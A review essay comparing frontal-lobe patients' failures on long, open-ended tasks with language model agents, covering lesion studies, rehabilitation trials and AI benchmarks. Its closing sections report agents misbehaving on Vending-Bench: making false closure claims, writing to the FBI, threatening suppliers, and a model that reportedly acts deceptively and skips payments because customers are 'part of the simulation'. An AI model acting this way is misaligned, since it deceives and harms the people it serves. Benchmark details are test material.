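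The result for verbal fluency is less clear. The patients produced eight fewer words over three minutes, and by the same calculation, fluid intelligence accounts for a little over four of them. Roca and colleagues treat the deficit as fully explained because the unexplained remainder was not statistically significant (p = .07), but a remainder of almost half is hard to dismiss, and other researchers have reported fluency deficits that fluid intelligence does not explain.

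A smaller group of 21 patients and 25 healthy people took a version of the Hotel Test with five jobs and a 15-minute limit. The patients deviated from an even division of their time by 585 seconds in total, compared with 319 for the healthy people. Scores correlated only weakly with fluid intelligence (.25), and the patients' deficit remained clear after adjustment for it.

Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, found the same split in 15 people with schizophrenia and 14 healthy people. Adjusting for fluid intelligence removed the differences on card sorting, fluency and Trail Making, but not on the Hotel Test, where the patients strayed from the optimal times by 519 seconds and the healthy people by 289. So people can have this kind of trouble without an injury to one spot in the frontal lobes.

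These findings create a problem for a simple explanation of why patients leave tasks undone. John Duncan, a Cambridge neuroscientist and a co-author of the Hotel Test studies, defines goal neglect as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* quotes this definition and lists the Six Elements, Multiple Errands and Hotel tests among those meant to reproduce the everyday demands involved. The definition fits a patient who can recite the rules of the Six Elements test but never starts the dictation.

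Duncan links goal neglect to fluid intelligence. In his account, the parts of a complicated task compete, and someone with less fluid intelligence is more likely to lose one. But adjusting for fluid intelligence removes most of the patients' deficit in card sorting and not in the Hotel Test, so either goal neglect has more than one cause or patients fail the Hotel Test for some reason other than goal neglect.

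After the adjustment, Roca's group averaged the remaining deficits on the Hotel Test and four other tests. Patients with more damage to the right front part of the frontal lobes did worse on this average, with a correlation of .59, while damage to the left front part or further back on either side had no clear effect. This pattern fits the case for area 10.

But three of the other four tests were short and led by the examiner. In one, patients had to tap the table when the examiner tapped once and do nothing when the examiner tapped twice. In another they explained proverbs, and in the third they finished a sentence with a word that made no sense in it. The fourth test asked them to spot tactless remarks in short stories. So fluid intelligence does not separate short tests from long ones, because some of the deficits it leaves unexplained show up within a few minutes of testing. The patients'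 unexplained deficits on the five tests were also only loosely related to one another, with a typical correlation of .14, which is weak support for a single fault behind all of them.

### Thirty-two patients with damage in different places

To explain these leftover deficits, Smith and colleagues tested 30 healthy people and 32 patients. Most of the patients had strokes or tumours, and their damage could be anywhere in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The study excluded people with head injuries. Participants took the Culture Fair, the nine-minute Hotel Test and two new tasks.

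The first, called Situations, had 12 short stories about everyday life. After each story, people answered a question about social behaviour, one about emotion and one about what to do. Each question had a good answer, a bad one and a plausible but second-best one.

The second was the switching task with the picture, the word and the blue square. The researchers wanted to know whether people become so absorbed in a job that they forget everything else, which could explain why patients stay too long on one job in the Hotel Test. If so, patients should find it harder to switch after 12 trials of the same kind than after four.

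| Average | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Culture Fair IQ | 96 | 107 |
| Hotel Test: total departure from an even split | 335 s | 158 s |
| Situations: wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Situations: time to a correct answer | 10.5 s | 7.0 s |
| Switching: extra delay after 12 trials compared with four | 0.66 s | 0.00 s |

All these differences were statistically significant, and those on the three tasks remained significant after adjustment for fluid intelligence. The published figures imply that the patients' lower fluid intelligence accounts for about 42 seconds of the 177-second gap on the Hotel Test, leaving about 135 seconds.

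The researchers then measured how much damage each patient had in two large networks. The multiple-demand network consists of areas in the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes behind them that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Duncan's group considers it the main basis of fluid intelligence. The default mode network is usually less active during a task than at rest, and becomes active when people let their minds wander, think about themselves or imagine a scene. It includes much of medial area 10, so damage to it might have explained the earlier results.

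Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −.53. Neither damage to this network nor damage to the default mode network predicted performance on the three tasks. On the Hotel Test, damage correlated with bad timing at .23 for the multiple-demand network and −.06 for the default mode network.

The correlations between the three tasks were also mostly weak. Patients' Hotel scores correlated at .23 with errors and .31 with slowness on Situations, and at −.01 with the extra switching delay. The only significant correlation between tasks was .43, between slowness on Situations and the switching delay.

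Finally, the researchers averaged each patient's adjusted results across the tasks and mapped the damage in the six who did worst. It lay on both sides of the brain, in frontal, parietal and more posterior areas. Among the 14 patients with purely frontal damage, the worst four had damage spread across the frontal lobes, whereas in the 2010 study it was mainly at the front.

### Tasks with many parts

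Smith and colleagues conclude that patients fail tasks like these because the tasks have many parts. Someone doing the Hotel Test has to read, sort papers, judge time, remember the instructions, decide when to stop and find the next job. Damage to any of these abilities can spoil the result, and a weakened ability can also pass late or wrong information to the others.

Suppose an injury has a 5% chance of disabling any one part, and the parts fail independently. About 10% of patients would then fail a task with two essential parts, and about 40% would fail a task with ten. If two ten-part tasks shared only one or two parts, mostly different patients would fail each. This would explain why rich tasks are sensitive to brain damage, why patients who fail them have damage in so many places, and why a patient's score on one task does little to predict their score on another.

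*Cognitive neuropsychological and neuroanatomic predictors of naturalistic action performance* gives some support to this view with evidence from people with left-hemisphere strokes. Their success at everyday tasks, such as making toast with butter and jam, depended on several abilities, including skilled movement, knowledge about objects and language comprehension. Some patients may have failed because they misunderstood the instructions, though the examiners used pictures and checked that patients knew what to do.

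Multiple sclerosis is harder to fit in. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (Goitia, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 patients with 42 healthy people. The patients did worse on card sorting, fluency and Trail Making, but these differences were not significant after adjusting for fluid intelligence. On the Hotel Test, the patients strayed by 466 seconds and the healthy people by 400, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the reverse of what one would expect, because the disease damages nerve fibres in many parts of the brain and so should disrupt a task with many parts more than a simple one. The patients had only mild disability, so the Hotel Test may have missed a small deficit, but the results still suggest that complexity alone does not make a test the most sensitive.

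The result on the switching task is also awkward, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. The task has few parts, and a cue tells people when to switch, yet patients did badly on it even after adjustment. They were slow in general, taking 2.4 seconds on trials with no switch compared with 1.6 for healthy people. But general slowness doesn't easily explain their extra delay after a long run on one job, because healthy people had no such delay that slowness could have lengthened. The patients seem to have had more trouble breaking away from a job they had been doing for a while.

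This is what the absorption explanation predicts, and it resembles the behaviour of the patients who stayed at their sums. But people with a long switching delay were no worse than others at dividing their time in the Hotel Test. Healthy people took around 40 seconds to do 12 trials, far less than the three minutes a person should spend on each hotel job. The cue was also easy to miss, and some patients may simply have stopped looking closely at the square.

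### How much do these results rule out?

With only 32 patients, the correlation of .23 between Hotel scores and damage to the multiple-demand network is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.13 to .54. The link could therefore be as strong as the one with fluid intelligence, or absent. The correlation for the default mode network was −.06, and its true value is unlikely to be above about .3, so a strong effect in the expected direction is unlikely.

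That finding does not rule out area 10. The 2011 study tied multitasking to the right lateral part of area 10, and the gateway hypothesis also places the ability to hold on to one's own thoughts on the lateral side, while the default mode network mainly covers the medial side. The network is also much larger than area 10, so a measure of damage to the whole network could easily miss the effect of losing one small but essential piece.

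The maps of the worst patients have a different problem because Smith and colleagues chose the six people by averaging scores on tasks that barely correlated. One patient might be included because of very poor timing in the Hotel Test, and another because of slow answers to the stories. If those failures have different causes, we would expect scattered damage even if each cause had a single location in the brain. Smith and colleagues also mapped the six people with the longest switching delays and again found scattered damage. We would learn more about the patients from 1991 by mapping the people who did worst on the Hotel Test alone.

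Those people appear to have been a distinct group. The patients' Hotel scores had a standard deviation of 277 seconds on a scale from 0 to 720, whereas scores spread evenly along the scale would have a standard deviation of only 208. The patients' scores must therefore have clustered towards the two ends, with few near the average of 335. Some patients divided their time well, and others hardly left the first job or two.

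Smith and colleagues also excluded patients with head injuries, which all three of the 1991 patients who prompted this research had. Their short Hotel Test left out the garage doors, the part closest to a delayed intention. They also did not select their 32 patients for passing the standard tests and failing at home. A mixed group can fail the Hotel Test for many reasons even if a few of its members share one specific fault. The results are therefore good evidence that a bad Hotel score does not indicate damage in one particular place in the brain, but much weaker evidence about whether patients with strategy application disorder have damage in common.

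### Larger and newer lesion studies

More recent work has also raised doubts about the link between fluid intelligence and the multiple-demand network. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Participants had to choose the missing piece of a pattern in each of 12 problems.

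| Group | Average correct, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.7 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.1 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.0 |

Only the frontal patients did significantly worse than healthy people, and those with right-sided damage did worst. Damage to the multiple-demand network made no detectable difference. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, based on 247 patients, also links reasoning to the right frontal lobe.

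The conflict with Smith and colleagues may be partly due to measurement. They recorded the volume of damage inside the network, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues recorded the percentage of each patient's damage that fell inside it. On the second measure, a tiny injury entirely within the network scores 100%, while a huge one that is half inside scores 50% despite destroying far more of the network. The group sizes were also very unequal, with 153 patients who had some damage to the network and 23 who had none.

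If right frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence, the link between the right front of the brain and multitasking is harder to interpret, because a large injury there may impair both abilities. Researchers therefore need to adjust for fluid intelligence, as the 2010 study did, before they attribute a multitasking failure to damage in area 10.

The location of brain damage only weakly predicts performance, even on the standard tests. In *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network*, maps of the damage predicted Trail Making scores with a correlation of .27 and Stroop scores with a correlation of .30, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between patients. A study of 32 people would usually miss an effect of that size. The low correlations for the Hotel Test are therefore not clear evidence that open-ended tasks depend on more scattered brain areas than short ones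 do.

The same work found that poor scores were associated with damage to connections within the network on the left side. Smith and colleagues measured damage to grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, but not to the fibres that link brain areas. Injuries in different places can cut the same connection. According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, methods that look for broken connections can find patterns that maps of the damaged spots miss. However, it is hard to tell an essential connection from its neighbours with these methods, because a stroke often destroys both. The scattered cases might share a broken connection, but nobody has shown this for the Hotel Test.

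*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to study a complicated task while still distinguishing its parts. It focuses on the ventromedial region, where damage also led to errors on the Iowa errands. Ten patients with damage there, eight with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 games of Four-in-a-Row against a computer. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins.

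A computer model of each player's moves estimated how many moves ahead the player looked, how well they judged a position, and how often they overlooked something important, such as three pieces already in a row. The ventromedial patients played worse than both other groups. They looked fewer moves ahead and overlooked important things more often.

This counts against the idea that damage almost anywhere can cause these failures, since patients with damage elsewhere played better. At least two parts of planning were impaired, so it doesn't favour a single deficit. It also points to a somewhat different place from the 2011 study. The ventromedial region overlaps the lower inner part of area 10, while the 2011 study implicated the outer part on the right.

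The researchers also gave a simpler planning game to a larger group, including 30 ventromedial patients, and found no difference between groups. But hardly anyone, healthy or not, seemed to plan ahead in the simpler game, so it could not have revealed a planning deficit, and the result is not good evidence of another case where patients pass the easy test and fail the hard one. Four-in-a-Row is also still much more like card sorting than like a morning of errands. It has one goal, the player can see everything they need to know on the board, and the computer's move is the player's cue to act.

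## Do reminders and training help?

Treatments can also test the explanations. On Shallice and Burgess's account, a patient doing the Hotel Test still intends to try every job, but the intention doesn't come to mind while he is sorting invoices. If so, a reminder should help even if it contains no instruction, because he already knows what to do. If he fails instead because he can't sort papers, judge time or find the next job, such a reminder should make little difference.

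### Tones in the Hotel Test

In *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002), Manly, Hawkins and colleagues gave ten brain-injured patients the 15-minute Hotel Test with and without occasional tones. Finishing all five jobs would have taken more than an hour, so the patients had to leave jobs unfinished to do well.

The examiner explained the tones in one sentence, saying that they might be a useful reminder to think about "what you are currently doing and your overall aims". The review *Goal Management Training for rehabilitation of executive functions* (Krasny-Pacini, Chevignard and Evans, 2014) quotes this sentence and adds that the tones never came at the best moment to switch jobs, so patients couldn't get an ideal score by switching whenever they heard one.

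Without the tones, the patients did significantly worse than healthy people of similar age and IQ. They often carried on with one job and left too little time for the others. With the tones they improved significantly, and on the important measures they no longer differed significantly from the healthy group. They may still have done worse than the healthy group, because with only ten patients a gap of more than half a standard deviation could remain without reaching significance, however many healthy people took part.

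Hearing a tone doesn't teach anyone to proofread or sort coins, so the patients must already have been able to do much of the work. Manly and colleagues therefore suggest using the tones in assessment. If a patient improves with them, goal neglect is a more likely cause of the bad score than poor memory or comprehension.

It is less clear why the tones worked. They interrupted the current job and, because of what the examiner had said, also reminded patients of the goal. They may have made patients more alert, or made them notice that time was passing. Comparing tones with silence can't separate these effects. Playing the same tones to patients who had been told to ignore them would be a better test.

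*Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* reports a brain-scanning experiment in which twelve healthy adults had five minutes to play four simple games twice each. In some runs they decided when to switch games, and in others a researcher told them to switch about every 37 seconds. The right outer part of area 10 was more active just before the switches they chose. They did equally well either way, so the difference doesn't reflect better or worse play. A prompt may therefore replace some of the work this area does. But these prompts told people exactly when to switch, which the hotel tones did not.

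Tones also failed to improve performance in a study by Sweeney's group, which Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe. Patients moved around a virtual storage unit choosing furniture. They also had to visit the front door every five minutes, keep shutting a particular door and label some items as fragile. Neither study trained patients to connect the tone with their goals, so some of Sweeney's patients may have heard it without thinking of those goals. Tones at random moments are also little help in remembering to visit a door every five minutes.

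### Teaching people to stop and check

Goal Management Training tries to teach patients to interrupt themselves. Ian Robertson developed it in the 1990s from John Duncan's theory that people control their behaviour with lists of goals and subgoals, which frontal patients have trouble making and using. Levine, Robertson and colleagues (2000), in *Rehabilitation of executive functioning*, taught it in five steps:

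1. **Stop.** The person pauses and turns their attention to the task, often with a catchphrase such as "Wait a minute!"
2. **Define the main task.** They state what they are trying to achieve.
3. **List the steps.** They split the goal into smaller ones.
4. **Learn the steps.** They memorise the list, for example by picturing it.
5. **Check.** They compare what they are doing with what they planned. If the two don't match, they go back to the first step.

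In one of the paper's examples, a woman starts tidying her flat for visitors, finds a letter she never answered, and spends an hour writing a reply. If she stopped and checked, she might notice that replying wasn't helping her get ready. Later versions of the course shorten the routine to "stop, state, split, check".

The first and last steps work much like a tone, except that patients have to prompt themselves. The middle three steps help with planning and memory, so improvement after the whole course would support the delayed-intention account less strongly than improvement with a tone alone.

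Levine and colleagues tested a one-hour version on 30 people who had been in hospital with a head injury three to four years earlier. They randomly chose 15 for the course, and the other 15 practised reading and tracing mirror images. Early scans of only nine of the 30 had shown damage involving the frontal lobes or, in one case, the basal ganglia, deep in the brain.

Before and after the hour, everyone did three paper tasks. In proofreading, they studied three instructions for up to a minute, then had to follow them from memory, such as circling the numbers in a paragraph and underlining the fruits and vegetables. In grouping, they marked people on a list by age and sex. In the third task, they answered questions about a seating plan.

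On the grouping task, the trained patients' median number of errors fell from six to zero. The other group made slightly more errors than before, but the change was small enough to be chance. On proofreading, the trained group made about as many errors as before and the other group made more, probably because the second version was harder. Both groups improved about equally on the seating plan.

The course had used proofreading and the seating plan as exercises, so only grouping could show whether the training carried over to a new task. Trained patients slowed down on the two exercises, which may have helped their accuracy. But on grouping, both groups got faster by a similar amount, so slowing down doesn't explain the drop in errors. All three tasks were short, with goals set by an examiner, and the patients did them in the same session as the training. The trial therefore gives little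 evidence about whether the training helps with open-ended tasks or whether its effects last into the following week.

### A second cook

Levine and colleagues also trained K.F., a 35-year-old university graduate. Like Penfield's sister, she had been a capable cook, but she could no longer cook a meal after an infection inflamed her brain. Her overall score on a set of executive tests was low average, well below what her education would suggest.

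K.F. had two sessions of the training, with recipes as exercises, then three sessions of cooking with a checklist. Each recipe was in a clear plastic wallet so she could tick off the steps with a washable pen. Before training, observers counted an average of 19 problems per cooking session, such as missing ingredients or steps in the wrong order. The count fell significantly after training and stayed down at visits one, three and six months later.

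Her diary matched what the observers found. She had trouble with eight of ten recipes before training, three of ten just after it and one of ten at three months. She used the checklist or told herself to "stop and think" on 14 of the 20 recipes she cooked after training. One of those 14 went wrong, compared with three of the six she cooked without either.

This result is useful for someone who wants to cook, but it doesn't show what caused the original problem. A checklist keeps the steps in view, so it would help a person who forgets them as well as one who fails to act on them. Nearly half of K.F.'s problems before training came from checking the instructions repeatedly, which doesn't fit a failure to stop and check. She may also have been recovering naturally. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues point out that the treatment began about five months after her illness, without enough earlier measurements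 to rule this out.

### Longer courses

In *Rehabilitation of executive functioning in patients with frontal lobe brain damage* (2011), Levine, Schweizer and colleagues tested a 14-hour course. Of the 19 patients, most of whom had had strokes, 11 took the course and 8 went to equally long classes on brain health. Only some were assigned to their group at random. The trained patients improved on a computer task in which they had to press a key for every digit except one, and on a puzzle that involved moving disks between pegs. But the course included an exercise in clapping for every fruit except pears, which is nearly the same as the computer task.

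There was no such gain on the Hotel Test. According to Krasny-Pacini and colleagues, the trained group did significantly worse on it than the other group immediately after the course. The patients' ratings of their own daily lives did not improve either.

Broader programmes have done better. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe a Dutch trial in which Spikman's group combined goal management with problem-solving therapy and practice on the patients' own goals. The comparison group spent the same amount of time on computer exercises. The trained patients made larger gains in an interview about work, social life, leisure and getting about, and did better on a simulated secretarial job. Everyone took the secretarial test only once, after training, so nobody could have improved by repeating it. But the two groups made similar progress towards their personal goals, which suggests that choosing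 a goal may help whatever the training.

One programme that added problem-solving improved performance on a modified version of the errands test, but a 43-hour programme produced no significant advantage on the test.

In *Effectiveness of goal management training® in improving executive functions*, Stamenova and Levine (2019) pooled 19 groups of people who had taken the training over several sessions. They measured gains in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

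| Outcome | Soon after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard executive tests | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Open-ended and other lifelike tests | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.14 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Ratings by carers or therapists | 0.34 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Measures of daily living | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Based on the spread of scores among Smith and colleagues' patients, 0.30 standard deviations would be about 83 seconds on the nine-minute Hotel Test, a little under half the gap between those patients and healthy people.

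Only six of the 17 groups with standard test scores had a follow-up, usually at six months, and those six may have differed from the rest. The larger figure at follow-up therefore doesn't mean that people kept improving. The gain in daily living comes from seven groups with very different results, and the measures ranged from interviews about activities to progress on personal goals.

The average also mixes different people and treatments. Only a little over half of the roughly 300 people trained had brain injuries, and the rest included healthy older adults and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Six of the 19 groups had no untrained comparison group, and 12 combined the training with something else. Levine also helped develop the course and is an author of its published manual. Five years earlier, Krasny-Pacini and colleagues had reviewed only brain injury studies and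 concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend the training on its own.

In *Fostering experiential learning of neurocognitive skills in brain injury tele-rehabilitation* (2025), patients who had online training with a coach gained 0.64 standard deviations on tests of attention and executive function and 0.41 on a complex, lifelike task. Patients who had their usual treatment hardly changed on either.

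### A text message that reads "STOP"

Text messages can serve as alerts in daily life, as the tones did. In an early experiment that Krasny-Pacini and colleagues review, brain-injured people had to phone an answering machine at set times each day for two weeks. After half an hour of goal management training, they received eight texts reading "STOP" on randomly chosen days. On those days they made more of the calls, and closer to the right time, even though the texts did not arrive when the calls were due.

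Gracey, Fish and colleagues extended this to people's own intentions in *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM)*. They randomly divided 74 people with brain injuries into two groups. The first group had two training sessions, then eight "STOP" texts each working day for three weeks. The second received information about brain injury, played Tetris, and got eight texts a day telling them to ignore the message. The second group then had the training and "STOP" texts for three weeks, while the first got no texts.

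Participants kept a diary of whether they had done what they intended. Those who finished carried out 3.7 percentage points more of their intentions with the treatment than without it. For someone with ten intentions a day, that is about one more intention carried out every three days. The advantage was seven points on the telephone task, which the researchers could score from the answering machine.

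The first three weeks allow a fairer comparison, because both groups were getting texts. Among everyone originally assigned, the treated group was only one point ahead, with a plausible range from nine points worse to 11 points better. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit in this comparison, so it remains unclear whether "STOP" does more than a meaningless buzz. About a fifth of participants dropped out, perhaps because of the daily recording and long assessments.

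The treatment did not improve scores on the Hotel Test, which people took without reminders. This suggests that the texts helped people work around their difficulty without reducing it. *A Naturalistic Intervention to Promote Executive Functions in Primary School Children* summarises a larger programme by Tornås and colleagues, which combined group training, "STOP" texts and a session on managing emotions. The trial compared 33 trained patients with 37 who attended lectures, and found the biggest benefits after six months. Because the trained patients received everything together, the trial can't show how much the texts contributed.

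### What this means for the two explanations

The effect of the tones in the hotel task is good evidence that some patients fail with most of their abilities intact. It fits less well with a version of the "many parts" account in which patients fail mainly because they can't do the jobs. But Smith and colleagues count deciding when to stop and finding the next job among the parts. A tone might help a patient who has lost one of those abilities, but not one who can't read the invoices.

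Researchers could test the two accounts by giving the tones to a mixed group like Smith's and looking at each person's scores, since an average over ten patients can't show how many of them improved. If nearly everyone who stayed too long on the first job improved, they would probably share a problem with calling up intentions. If only a few did, the same bad score would probably have several causes.

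Even a clear benefit would not prove that the patients had trouble with delayed intentions in particular. A tone should help whether an intention fails to return after a delay, as Shallice and Burgess describe, or a goal fades because attention lapses. The developers of Goal Management Training now explain it mainly in terms of sustained attention, the ability to keep a goal active while doing something else. Gracey and colleagues mention a scanning study in which random tones reduced activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the network for sustained attention, without improving performance on the digit task.

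The delayed-intention account suggests why training alone might not be enough. A patient who has learned to stop and check must still remember to do it, unprompted, in the middle of another task, which is itself a delayed intention. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe a woman who got round this problem after treatment for a brain tumour. She first practised with tones, then learned to treat ordinary distractions at work as her signal to stop and think about what she was meant to be doing, and she was able to go back to her job.

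## Do language model agents show both halves of the pattern?

The comparison with frontal patients holds only if the same model passes short tests and fails long, self-directed tasks. A high test score from 2026 and a failed long run from early 2025 don't show this, because they come from different models and models improve quickly.

Language model agents only partly match the pattern of passing short tests but failing long tasks. Models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed at long, simple jobs, but those that researchers gave the short clinical tests tended to do badly on them too. Newer models keep to a goal much better, though some still break rules or leave things undone on long tasks.

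### Short problems

The best models now score close to the maximum on short problems with a set goal and a definite answer. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When that tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

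Agents' scores on longer work can look much worse. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions in mid-2026, but passed only 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on a test for agents called Agents' Last Exam. (The 93% includes questions that Fable 5 refused and an older model then answered. If refusals count as failures, the score is 56%.)

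That gap resembles the patients' pattern, but it is weak evidence that agents share it. Unlike the errands, the agent tasks may include hard steps, so they may simply be harder than the science questions. To test for the pattern in agents, we need long tasks made of easy steps, and the same models' scores on tests of executive function.

### Card sorting, flankers and colour words

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave such tests to six open models from 2024, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. They first tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, then added a text version of Wisconsin card sorting and the flanker task, in which a person responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the others.

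| Test | Range across the six models | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% (manages about seven digits) |
| Repeating 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% (manages about five) |
| Remembering numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Spotting a letter that repeats from three turns back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task, when the outer letters conflict | roughly 40–60% | 93–96% |
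| Card sorting, correct choices | 12–32% | 77% |

The models' memory scores were mostly as good as people's or far better, which is unsurprising because the models had the whole list available as text. But guessing among four piles would get about 25% of the cards right, so the models had hardly learned the sorting rules. Telling them the strategy raised the best sorting score to about 50%.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this helped on the flanker task. A small Llama model rose from 47% to 91% on the conflicting rows. It helped much less with card sorting, where the best reasoning model reached 53%, and some of the written reasoning ran past 30,000 tokens without arriving at an answer. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.)

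A perseverating patient keeps following the old rule after it changes. The models rarely did this in the 2026 results, where at most 9% of choices followed the old rule under the basic instructions. But *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work with the same six models, reports 31 to 50%. Because the figure changed so much between two versions of one test, we can't use it to judge whether models and patients fail in the same way. In the earlier version, all six models also got worse as the dialogue went on, though the whole test was only 102 cards long.

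EVR, by contrast, did very well at card sorting. Models that fail to find the first rule are more like the one 1991 patient who also did badly on short frontal tests. These models were fairly small, though, and old by the standards of late 2026.

In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the Stroop test to two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed the models pictures of colour words and told them to name the ink colour. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, when the words didn't match their ink, GPT-4o got 91% right with five words in the picture, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better at first but fell to 24% with 40 words. People stay at around 95% even when the test lasts up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop'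 psychological test*.

Long lists alone don't explain the drop. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that the models still read the words almost perfectly on long lists and named the colours very well when word and ink matched. Dolan's (2026) *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* reports that they were also nearly perfect at naming the colour of rows of Xs. They failed when a word named a different colour from its ink, and then they mostly read the word.

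In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. It identified the picture as a Stroop test, then got three of the ten colours wrong. This resembles frontal patients who can explain a task but can't do it, though it is only an anecdote from a single conversation, and nobody had set the model a task.

These results are already dated, but when Patel and his colleagues ran a smaller check in September 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better. In its "Thinking" mode, however, GPT-5 could write and run a short program that read off the colours without a mistake. Patel told Dolan that this defeats the purpose of the test, as it would if a person blurred their vision to avoid reading. He is right if the question is what the model can do unaided. But an agent in normal use has tools, and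 using them is as legitimate as a patient like K.F. cooking with a checklist.

Passing with five words and failing with 40 also differs from passing the Stroop test and failing the errands. A 40-word list has one instruction and one kind of response, with nothing to schedule, and most people would finish it in about a minute. By a clinic's standards, GPT-4o failed the Stroop test. None of these studies tested a model from 2026, so they don't show whether current models would pass.

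### Running a vending machine

The long task that most resembles the errands is the simulated business in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers with a search engine, order stock by email, tell a helper program to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, and the agent decides when to do it.

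A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually uses about 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its own history, but it can keep unlimited notes. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped (average) |
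|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (still selling at the end) |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very well in its best run. The agent tracked its stock of each product and its daily sales, and identified that it sold more at weekends, which the person did not. In its worst run it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered on the morning it was due, before the goods had arrived, and told the helper to stock them. After the resulting errors, it announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime.

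Other models failed after the same small misreading. o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, one of which demanded compliance within one second. In most cases the agent could have recovered by waiting a few hours and checking the inventory again.

This is good evidence that these agents could do each part of the job and still fail at the whole. Some of them stuck with one matter and left the rest of the job undone, like the patients who never moved on from their sums. But the agents' trouble usually began with a factual error, whereas a patient's sums may all be correct. Manly's patients also improved when they heard an occasional tone, while reminders didn't get the agents back to the task. Whenever an agent sent a message without using a tool, the program prompted it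 to continue its mission. Sonnet received this prompt repeatedly and replied that there was no longer a business to run.

The failures were also erratic. The same model with the same instructions could triple its money in one run and sell nothing in another, and one Gemini agent stopped working for hundreds of messages and then resumed. Nobody has given a frontal patient the same errands five times, starting fresh each time, so we can't compare patients with agents on this. Sales usually stopped some time after the agent's 30,000-token memory had filled up, so a full memory is not a simple explanation for the failures.

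The human baseline is weak because it comes from one run by one person. Backlund and Petersson argue that people would vary much less than the models did, which is plausible, but a single run can't show it. Comparing averages also favors o3-mini, because its runs covered more simulated days. It gained roughly $4 per day, while the person gained about $5.

A harder version has since replaced this one. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with delays and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. Andon Labs, which made both versions, has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. The models of late 2025 made far less, but they stayed coherent for longer than earlier models, and much of what they lacked was business analysis. Falling short of $63,000 is therefore not in itself a sign of disorganisation, since many well-organised people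 would also run a vending machine badly.

Andon Labs now reports a different kind of misconduct. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by several Claude models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 improved, but that Claude Fable 5 regressed and found ways to justify what it did. A slide from a talk at AI Engineer (2026) shows Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

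An agent that skips a payment to make more money is still pursuing its goal. It resembles someone who finishes every errand by ignoring the rules, and scoring it in dollars rewards that. The remark also makes the simulation a doubtful guide to real behaviour, since a model may treat real customers differently. Andon Labs has responded by putting agents in charge of real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where they have interviewed and hired staff. Anthropic had earlier let a Claude agent run a small shop to see how the simulated results carried over.

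### Keeping to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fictional investment fund while other people in the simulation kept challenging their goal. The agent's first instructions tell it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It buys and sells shares in steps that each represent three months. It may receive emails and news articles that favour the opposite goal, but none of them contains an order to switch.

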